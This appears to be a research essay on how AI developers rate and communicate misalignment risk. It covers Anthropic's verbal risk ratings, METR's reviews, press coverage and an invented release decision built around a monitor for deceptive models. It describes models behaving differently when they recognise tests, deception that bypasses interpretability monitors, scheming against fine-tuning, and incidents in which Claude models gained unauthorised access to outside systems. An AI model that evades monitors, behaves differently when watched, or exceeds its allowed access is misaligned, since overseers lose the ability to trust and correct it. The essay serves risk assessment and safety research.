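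Interpretability may matter more, though less visibly, in how Anthropic tests the model's behaviour. A model could behave well because it recognises a test, so Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both normally and while trying to suppress internal activity that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. The results with suppression are reassuring only if the suppressed activity carries that belief. This is a mechanistic claim about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic does not grade it when discussing these runs. Researchers could test it with a scrambled control like the one Eftekharizadeh used.

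### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic used similar wording before its policy required these reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the models in use at the time. Anthropic has published a few more ratings since then.

| Report | Main models | Rating for misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
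| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that only selected customers could use. The report's rating shows that, on a scale with few levels, a risk can grow several times over without changing its label. A risk that started at 0.1% and doubled with each report would reach 0.8% by the fourth, and "very low" could describe it in all four.

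The assessments of Mythos Preview and previous models also differ in scope. In February Anthropic included innocent mistakes by a model in the sabotage threat, but in April it excluded "honest mistakes". The April assessment also considered six pathways to harm instead of eight, because Mythos Preview was not generally available. A reader who compares only the ratings can't tell how much these changes offset the rise.

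In April, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant danger at its models' level of capability at the time, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic narrowed one of its reassurances. It had originally written that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the corrected version, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least for the kinds of misalignment already found in Mythos Preview. The rating stayed the same, so someone who followed only the rating would have missed the change.

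Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* raised the rating for misalignment to "low" after a series of security incidents at AI companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four of Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

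One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August, so when it rated the model in February, it lacked some of the most relevant evidence.

In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". It thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz quotes the second phrase in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report.

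It may seem odd to raise a risk level because of uncertainty. In February Anthropic had kept the two apart when it rated novel weapons. But doubts about an argument for a tiny risk usually do make the risk larger. Suppose the arguments imply a risk of 0.1%, and the incidents then convince Anthropic that there is a one-in-ten chance the arguments are unsound, in which case the risk is 3%. The overall risk becomes

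(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 3%) = 0.39%,

almost four times the original figure. The higher rating is therefore reasonable. A reader who sees only "low", though, can't tell whether Anthropic found the models more dangerous or came to trust its own reasoning less. More safeguards would help in the first case and better evidence in the second.

Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would have been misleading and leans towards "medium". He points out that nobody has strictly defined these levels, which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". Without definitions, he and Anthropic might disagree about the risk itself or only about which word describes it.

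Mowshowitz notes that the August report also corrected February's rating of the risk from known kinds of weapons, from "very low" to "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), links the correction to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safety filters that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Corrections like this are valuable because they begin a record of how often a "very low" rating proves correct.

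### An argument with a grade for each factor

In August Anthropic set out the case for its misalignment rating more formally. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after safeguards have done their work. It then split naturally arising misalignment into three kinds and broke each down into three factors:

risk = (chance that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent).

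Anthropic grades the factors in words, sometimes giving one grade to two factors together.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | Expected harm "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive: it would appear across a broad range of inputs | Occurrence "very unlikely", harm not graded | "Somewhat likely" |
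| Unknown and context-dependent: it would appear only in narrow circumstances | Expected harm "low", with less confidence | "Likely" |

For risks outside the table, Anthropic considers its list of eight pathways to harm sufficient and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low".

This structure makes it easier to disagree with a specific rating. Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects the "somewhat likely" in the same row, because such misalignment would already have escaped detection and Anthropic probably wouldn't have prevented the harm. He also observes that the total risk can't be lower than the "low" risk from engineered misalignment. By that logic, Anthropic's claims could never have added up to "very low".

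Readers can criticise the grades, but multiplying them gives a very imprecise result. If "low" means 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. With three low factors, the range is a thousandfold.

If the two factors vary independently, the ends of the range are less likely than the middle. If each factor is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 5% and 10%, the product will fall between about 0.02% and 0.48% nine times out of ten, which is still a 23-fold range. But the factors may not vary independently, because a team that uses "low" loosely in one place will probably do so in another.

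Borrowing an official scale doesn't solve the problem. In US intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on that scale, but suppose it means that safeguards would prevent 50–70% of the harm, leaving 30–50%. The first and last factors in the second row of the table would then multiply to between 1.5% (5% × 30%) and 10% (20% × 50%). On the IPCC's scale, where "very unlikely" means 0–10%, the range would be 0–5%. Anthropic presumably has much smaller probabilities in mind, but a reader can't work them out from the words.

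Some of the grades aren't probabilities. "Low" expected harm, for example, combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be, so putting a number on it requires choosing a unit of harm.

The three products are then added together, and the largest dominates the sum. If two are 0.01% and the third is 1%, the total is 1.02%, and further work on the first two would hardly change it. A committee would want to know which kind of misalignment contributes most, but the first and third rows of the table have the same grades, so readers can't tell from the grades which of those two contributes more.

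Finally, some of the claims depend on others. Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose the overall risk is 0.1% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. If "unlikely" means 2%, the risk is about 0.2%. If it means 45%, the top of the range for "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, the risk is about 2.3%, more than ten times as high.

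Nobody has data from which to calculate these probabilities, which is the best defence of the verbal grades. But Anthropic's staff must have rough estimates in mind, or they couldn't judge that the factors combine to "very low". If Anthropic published these as wide ranges, outsiders could check the multiplication.

### How the one-word change was reported

News outlets reported the new rating accurately but changed the reasons for it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) states that Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", "citing recent cybersecurity incidents". That sentence doesn't mention Anthropic's uncertainty, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had measured a higher risk.

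The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* included more of the explanation, including Anthropic's view that "very low" was probably still justified. But it also said that Anthropic "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". Anthropic had not published a number, and the incidents were new evidence because they showed that the company could overlook serious misbehaviour for months.

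The blog post about the filters describes two threat models as having "moved up in severity", although Anthropic's stated reason for the misalignment rating concerned its own uncertainty rather than the severity of the harm. The post also says the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'", but that rating was "very low" in February, so by this account a third rating had risen too.

Readers can mistake a numbered heading for a ranking of severity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes "Threat Model 2" as covering "smaller hazards" than Threat Model 1. But Anthropic's second autonomy threat model is automated research, which the company thinks could lead to humanity losing control over civilisation.

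The largest shift is in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry presents the reason for the higher misalignment rating as a second rating, for cybersecurity. Anthropic did not rate the threat of cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd. The entry also states that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz, who had worked through the 186-page report, could only list several plausible reasons, including that the company might have specialised the model for internal work.

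Five accounts are too few to show how the coverage as a whole treated the change, and nobody has tested what readers took from it. Still, the errors resemble those made with IARC's groups and the CIA's judgement on COVID-19. The accounts repeated the label but did not always convey what it measured or why it had changed.

### Agreement with a rating and doubts about its support

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reporting four times in 2026. In March it examined a separate report on sabotage, in which Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 the same rating, "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but identified places where further analysis would improve the report. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version and other materials, then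 a revised draft, which METR also reviewed.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explained that the "very low" rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. None of the 16 thought that anyone could turn the model into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic argued from this that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low.

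Even if the 16 were a random sample, a result of 0 out of 16 is consistent with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing with them (the upper limit at 95% confidence). More importantly, the share of staff who believe something is not the probability that it is true. The same people's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

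In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they didn't change their conclusions before publication. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

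Two people can agree on a rating like this and still disagree about how the risk will change as models improve. In April, Anthropic split the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company puts these at 1% and 10%, while a reviewer puts them at 10% and 1%. Both get a risk of 0.1% and call it "very low". If a later model were capable enough to succeed every time, the company would expect a risk of 1% and the reviewer 10%. Jurkovic and colleagues' reasons for agreeing with the rating rest on a low chance of success, and such reasons stop holding as models improve.

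For the fourth review, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. METR could dispute whether the models had crossed the threshold because Anthropic had defined it with a number. "Low" is so broad that METR could accept it while doubting one of the main judgements in the same part of the report.

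### How far current tools can be relied on

Interpretability evidence played a small part in February's ratings, but it may soon have to play a larger one. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact, but it now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

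It has proved difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. It also uses interpretability to investigate what models were "thinking" during incidents like those in the cybersecurity tests, but it doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

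This is consistent with the modest role that Anthropic gave interpretability in February, but other parts of the February argument have weakened since then. Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4.6 having little ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. As written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is doing, more of the case for a "low" rating will have to rest on findings about the model's internals. Anthropic would then need to estimate how often its tools miss a dangerous goal, and the phrase "likely, though not certain" doesn't give that rate.

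## One deployment decision worked through with a label and with probabilities

Whether a release is sensible can depend on how often a monitor misses dangerous goals. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A developer wants to release a model but worries that it has a deceptive disposition, meaning a lasting tendency to mislead users, which ordinary tests haven't revealed. Researchers have identified a circuit that produces deceptive answers in their experiments. They grade this claim "triangulated", the second-highest of the five tiers, because several independent methods support it. They then build a monitor that raises an alarm when the circuit becomes active, and run it on a sample of realistic conversations. No alarm goes off, and the release committee has to decide how reassuring that is.

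### What the silence is worth

Before the test, the committee puts the chance that the model has a deceptive disposition at 5%. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the disposition runs through the circuit the researchers found and a 40% chance that it runs through other parts of the model. The monitor detects 90% of the dispositions that run through the circuit and raises a false alarm for 5% of honest models.

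Imagine 10,000 such models. Of these, 500 are deceptive, 300 of them through the known circuit. The monitor catches 270 of the 300 and misses 30. It also misses the 200 that deceive by another route, so 230 deceptive models pass. Of the 9,500 honest models, 475 set off false alarms and 9,025 pass. The chance that a model that passed is deceptive is therefore

230 / (230 + 9,025) ≈ 2.5%.

(If the 200 also set off false alarms 5% of the time, the figure is 2.4%.)

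Suppose one committee member sees only the word "triangulated" and takes it to mean that the monitor catches 95% of deceptive models. That member would expect 25 of the 500 deceptive models to pass, and would calculate the chance that a passing model is deceptive as 25 / (25 + 9,025), or about 0.3%.

Suppose also that releasing the model brings a benefit of 10 and that a deceptive model would do harm of 1,000 in the same units. If p is the probability that the model is deceptive, the expected value of release is 10 − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below 1%.

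| | With the actual rates | With the label read as 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models that pass, out of 500 | 230 | 25 |
| Chance that a model that passed is deceptive | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Expected value of release | −15 | +7 |

Misreading the label reverses the decision, even though the label was accurate. The researchers graded their confidence that this circuit produces deceptive answers in their experiments, and that claim includes neither the 60% nor the 90%.

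Of the 230 deceptive models that pass, 200 don't use the circuit at all, so more work on the circuit would help very little. A second silent sample would lower the chance of deception only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and a monitor that never missed activity in the circuit would lower it only to 2.2%. To get below 1%, the committee would need to know that about 91% of deceptive dispositions run through the circuit, instead of 60%, and upgrading the claim to "validated" wouldn't show that.

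On these numbers, the test couldn't have changed the decision. Release was too risky at a 5% probability of deception and still is at 2.5%, and an alarm would have raised the probability to about 36%. The test is useful only in combination with others. If a different kind of test had the same false alarm rate and caught more than about 62% of the deceptive models this one misses, the probability would fall below 1% when neither test raised an alarm.

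### A weak label on an alarming finding

Suppose instead that nobody has built a monitor, and researchers report that ablating a few attention heads makes the model give fewer misleading answers. This is their only experiment, so they label the claim "causally suggestive". They estimate that they would get this result from 40% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, since honest mistakes can look like deception. The result is four times as likely if the model is deceptive as if it is honest, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

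Before the finding, the odds of a deceptive disposition were 5 to 95. The finding multiplies those odds by four, to 20 to 95, which is a probability of 20/115, or about 17%.

With a harm of 1,000, the committee should have refused to release the model even at 5%. So take a milder harm of 100, which makes release worthwhile below 10%. Suppose also that a further study would settle the question but that the delay would cost 5. The options then have these expected values:

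| | Before the finding (5%) | After the finding (17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5.0 | −7.4 |
| Study first, release if the model is honest | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Before the finding, releasing the model at once is slightly better than waiting for the study. After the finding, the committee should wait, although there is still an 83% chance that the model is honest. The two options were so close that even a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would have justified the delay. A member who dismissed the finding as "only suggestive" would still vote to release at once, which is now the worst option.

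A high tier doesn't guarantee a high likelihood ratio either. Suppose researchers prove that the model has a circuit for recognising deception in text. If 95% of deceptive models and 90% of honest ones have such a circuit, finding it would raise the probability of a deceptive disposition from 5% to only 5.3%, however good the experiments were.

### How doubts add up

The 2.5% figure depends on five assumptions: the researchers found the right circuit, the circuit works the same way in the version up for release, the monitor measures it correctly, the sample resembles real use, and the model does not behave differently when someone is watching. Suppose the committee is 90% sure of each one.

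If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It could be as low as 50% if no two claims are ever false together, because their 10% chances of being false then add up to a 50% chance that one of them is false. It could be as high as 90% if the claims can only be false all at once, through a single mistake such as testing the wrong model.

### Probabilities in Assurance 2.0

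Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing safety cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes three layers of review, with probabilities used only in the last. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and that evidence supports its lowest claims. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail. After dealing with those, they estimate their confidence in each of the lowest claims and use these estimates to calculate their confidence in the conclusion.

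A weak but alarming finding can matter in the search for defeaters whatever its tier. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who applied the method to AI, explain that if reviewers can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it. The "causally suggestive" finding about misleading answers could therefore block the case for release, without any calculation, until someone investigated it.

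Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried the calculations on part of a safety case. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and shut the model down within one. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps gives about 22% for the whole claim. Adding up the doubts, as in the worst case above, leaves zero confidence.

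Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both calculations give very low confidence in the conclusion of any long argument and largely ignore how the claims support that conclusion. A more thorough safety case can get a lower score because it contains more claims. In the new method, reviewers choose a formula that fits the argument. Multiplication is still right for the seven-day claim, because each step depends on the one before.

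The choice of formula matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and no two fail together | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | average of the three | 85% |
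| The strongest covers everything the others do | the highest of the three | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole problem, with independent errors | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

The last row is valid only if the lines of evidence fail independently, though a developer will be tempted to rely on it anyway. With two claims at 49% each, the formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For two monitors on the same circuit, it would be close to 49%, because both miss deception that runs through other parts of the model.

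Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying by the reviewers' confidence that the evidence is diverse. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If their errors are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%.

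That last step seems too harsh, because it leaves the developer less confident than testing alone did. It treats the conclusion as having no support if the methods overlap, but even complete overlap would leave the 95% from testing. Weighting the two possibilities gives (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%.

### Doubts about calculated confidence

The best-known criticism of such calculations is a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results.

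One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards, with good evidence that the developer has dealt with each. The technique gives a score of 0.80 for the safety of the whole system. When they changed the evidence for one hazard to strongly negative, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence for the other 20 outweighed it. They then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08.

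With another technique, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. Hardly anyone who distrusted the list that much would still be 86% sure that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the techniques work in practice. The proponents of one had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and those of another had surveyed 21 safety experts. The rest relied on worked examples and the underlying mathematical theory. Few of the proposals specified how to use the result, so a reader who saw 80% confidence couldn't tell whether that was enough to deploy a system.

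Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would reject the hazard examples at the first stage, before calculating anything, because they couldn't accept a claim as true when the evidence was strongly against it. This answers the examples well, but reviewers must still decide when a claim is true enough to proceed. A claim that deceptive dispositions run through the known circuit, held at 60%, would presumably fail. The committee would correctly refuse to release the model, but it wouldn't learn how far the evidence falls short.

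The reply also doesn't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted to know whether different analysts get similar results, whether dividing the same argument differently changes the results, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no such tests.

Tier labels haven't passed these tests either. Several of the twelve techniques start from ratings on a five-point verbal scale, so replacing numbers with words wouldn't fix them. Graydon and Holloway found faults mostly in how the techniques combine judgements. The weakest-link rule for tiers at least avoids the first fault, because 20 good results can't offset one bad one.

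The inputs are a separate problem. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The panel gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 19% to the worry that models scheme and resist fine-tuning. The estimates typically varied by only about 5 percentage points over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but Graydon and Holloway point out that someone who always reports medium confidence is repeatable too. More encouragingly, the panel was better calibrated than forecasts from the website Metaculus on a selected set of questions. However, those questions had known answers, and nobody can yet look up whether a defeater in a safety case holds.

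### The case for numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed.

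Friedman and colleagues tested whether people who forecast world events can use finer distinctions than such phrases allow. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded the forecasts into two, three or seven ranges. Two ranges correspond to phrases such as "we judge", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official US likelihood terms. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future.

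The precision lost by using a label may matter most for unlikely catastrophes. According to a US Holocaust Memorial Museum account of related research, Friedman observed that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. In the release decision, probabilities of 0.3% and 2.5% led to opposite choices, but "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale covers both.

These results may not fully apply to interpretability. The forecasters answered questions that judges could later settle, and many had training or worked in teams. A researcher who estimates how likely a circuit is to carry deception may never learn whether it does. The researcher may also be overconfident, in which case rounding could help. But the forecasting study shows that subjective judgements can contain information that is lost when they are converted to verbal categories.

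Categories can also put risks in the wrong order. A risk matrix is a grid that combines a level of likelihood with a level of severity and colours each cell by priority. Suppose a matrix counts likelihoods above 10% and harms above 100 as high, and colours a hazard green if neither is high and yellow if only one is. A hazard with a 9% chance of a harm of 90 is green, and one with an 11% chance of a harm of 10 is yellow. A team that followed the colours would deal with the yellow hazard first, although its expected harm is 1.1 and the green hazard's is 8.1.

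*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits Anthony Cox with proving, more than a decade earlier, that risk matrices can perform worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Matrices remain popular because they are simple and need little data, which also makes tier labels attractive. A committee that sets a tier label beside a severity level has in effect made a risk matrix with a worse likelihood axis than usual, because the tier isn't even a rough measure of likelihood.

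Organisations sometimes avoid giving numerical uncertainty because they fear losing trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust, using five experiments with 5,780 people. It reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The participants were members of the public reading about topics such as immigration and global warming, so a release committee might react differently. But the result gives no reason to think that a safety team would lose more trust by giving a range than by giving a vague warning.

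### The case for labels

The 1986 Challenger disaster shows the danger of trusting numbers too much. Engineers seriously doubted that the space shuttle's rubber seals would hold in cold weather, but they could not quantify the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby write that management relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for what nobody knew. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The engineers' doubts were imprecise but well founded, and would have been a better guide than precise estimates without a sound basis.

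Graydon and Holloway add that a number can be more dangerous than a word even if both are equally unreliable, because readers give it more credit. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a textbook on intelligence: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction"? Giving a range partly answers this worry, and researchers needn't make distinctions that don't affect the decision. The release decision would be the same at 60% and 70%, but it depends on whether the probability is 0.5% or 2%.

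The 5% starting probability is harder to justify, because no one has a record of how many similar models turned out to be deceptive. A tier label doesn't require the committee to state such a figure, but the decision still depends on one, because releasing the model makes sense only if the probability that it is deceptive is below 1%.

The committee can, however, make the question easier by working backwards. With the actual detection rates, a silent monitor brings the probability below 1% if the starting probability was below about 2%. The members then only have to decide whether the starting probability was above or below 2%, and they can ask anyone who believes it was 1% to explain why.

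Disputes about what counts as a correct explanation are a more serious obstacle to using probabilities. If two teams can't agree on how a network works, nobody can check whether a claim given a 70% probability was true. For example, Lan and colleagues report that differences in method made the two accounts of networks that combine permutations impossible to compare directly, though a third study later showed that both were partly correct. They also cite evidence that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. A grader could still give each account a tier by checking which experiments its authors had done.

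Researchers can attach the probability to a result that everyone can observe. For example, they could give a 70% chance that ablating a circuit will at least halve the rate of deceptive answers on 1,000 new prompts, rather than a 70% chance that the circuit is "the" mechanism for deception. Another team can then test the prediction. A release committee would usually prefer this kind of prediction too, since it cares more about what the model will do than about which description of the circuit is best.

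Labels also take little work to assign, since a grader can check a list of experiments in an afternoon. Some methods for calculating confidence take an enormous amount of work. One technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed requires nine probabilities and a further table for every step of the argument, and a safety case might have thousands of steps. The release decision needed only a starting probability, three rates, and the size of the benefit and harm. Most of the effort went into finding the rates. A committee that uses only a label skips that work, so it decides without knowing them.

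A shared checklist should make labels more consistent too, as GRADE's criteria did for medical evidence. Experts' probability estimates can vary widely. Some of that variation is noise, but it can also be informative, as it was when President Obama asked why estimates about bin Laden's compound differed.

### A report that includes both

The tier label and the probabilities answer different questions, so a research team can report both. For the release decision, a short report might read:

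- Finding and tier: this circuit produces deceptive answers in our experiments. Triangulated.
- Scope: the release version of the model, in English, on questions about its own work. We haven't tested long tasks or other languages.
- Detection rate: the monitor catches 90% of deception that runs through the circuit and raises false alarms for 5% of honest models. When we trained 40 copies of the model to deceive in different ways, 24 used the circuit. We therefore estimate that 60% of deceptive dispositions would use it (plausible range 45–75%).
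- Probability: about 2.5% that the model has a deceptive disposition, starting from 5%. If the starting figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the range is 0.7% to 6.5%.
- What would change this: evidence that at least 91% of deceptive dispositions use the circuit, or a silent result from a different kind of test. Another silent sample from this monitor would make little difference.

The probability range includes the 1% threshold, so an executive eager to release could cite the lower end and a cautious one the upper end. The committee should base the release decision on the best estimate, 2.5%, and use the range to decide whether more research is worthwhile. It probably is here, because finding out how much deception bypasses the circuit could change the decision, though further work on the circuit itself would not.

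The tier is still useful in this report because outside researchers can see from it what kind of evidence exists and challenge that evidence. If someone found a flaw that the methods shared, the team would have to reconsider both the tier and the 90%.

A longer report can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases used only to rubber-stamp a decision, and argue that a safety case should follow a system from early development until it goes out of use. So besides a date, the report should list events that would make it obsolete, such as further training of the model.

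The committee members also have to understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether it matters. A member might write: "I don't know how the researchers trace a circuit, but I know that the monitor misses deception that takes another route, which accounts for most of the remaining risk." That member could vote responsibly, but someone who thought the monitor caught 95% of deceptive models could not, even if they could explain circuit tracing.

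### Calibrating tiers on planted mechanisms

Retesting published findings would show how many claims in each tier hold up, but a retest can repeat the original test's mistake. Models with planted mechanisms provide a more reliable check because their designers know the right answer. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, consists of small transformers that researchers trained to contain known circuits.

A calibration study could give graders 200 claims about such models. Half would describe the planted mechanism correctly, and the rest would describe a plausible but wrong alternative. For example, a wrong claim might say that a circuit copies the word a fixed number of positions earlier, when the circuit actually tracks the word's meaning. The graders would run the usual experiments and assign tiers without knowing which claims were true. The organisers would then count how many claims in each tier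 were true.

Suppose 60 of the 100 true claims reach "triangulated" but only 6 of the 100 false ones do. In this study, 60 of the 66 triangulated claims, or 91%, are true. That figure depends on the organisers' decision to make half the claims true, so it would be a mistake to print it next to the label in a safety case. If only one in ten claims that researchers propose about real models is true, only 53% of the claims the same graders label "triangulated" would be true.

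The study should therefore report the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 6%, or 10. A committee can combine this with its own view of how plausible the claim was beforehand, as it did with the alarming finding. The ratio would be uncertain, because with only 6 false claims in the tier, the true rate behind the 6% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. That would put the ratio between about 5 and 27, and organisers would need many more false claims to narrow that range.

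Tests on planted mechanisms can also show that a trusted method works less well than it seems, as happened with the top-scoring method for GPT-2 Small in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

Small models with tidy circuits are probably easier to study than large ones, so a ratio measured on them is likely to be too favourable. The training may also leave a second, unplanned route for the same behaviour, in which case a claim the organisers mark as false could be partly true. They would have to check for this by ablating the planted circuit and confirming that the behaviour disappears.

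Estimating the 60% in the release decision requires a different experiment, because the figure concerns how deception works across many possible models. Researchers can plant the behaviour without choosing the mechanism, as in the insecure-code experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. They can then train many copies to deceive in different ways and count how many use the known circuit. Deliberately trained deception may use a different mechanism from deception that arises by accident. A careful team would therefore report how much its result varied between training methods, and widen the range if, for example, one method gave 80% and another 30%.
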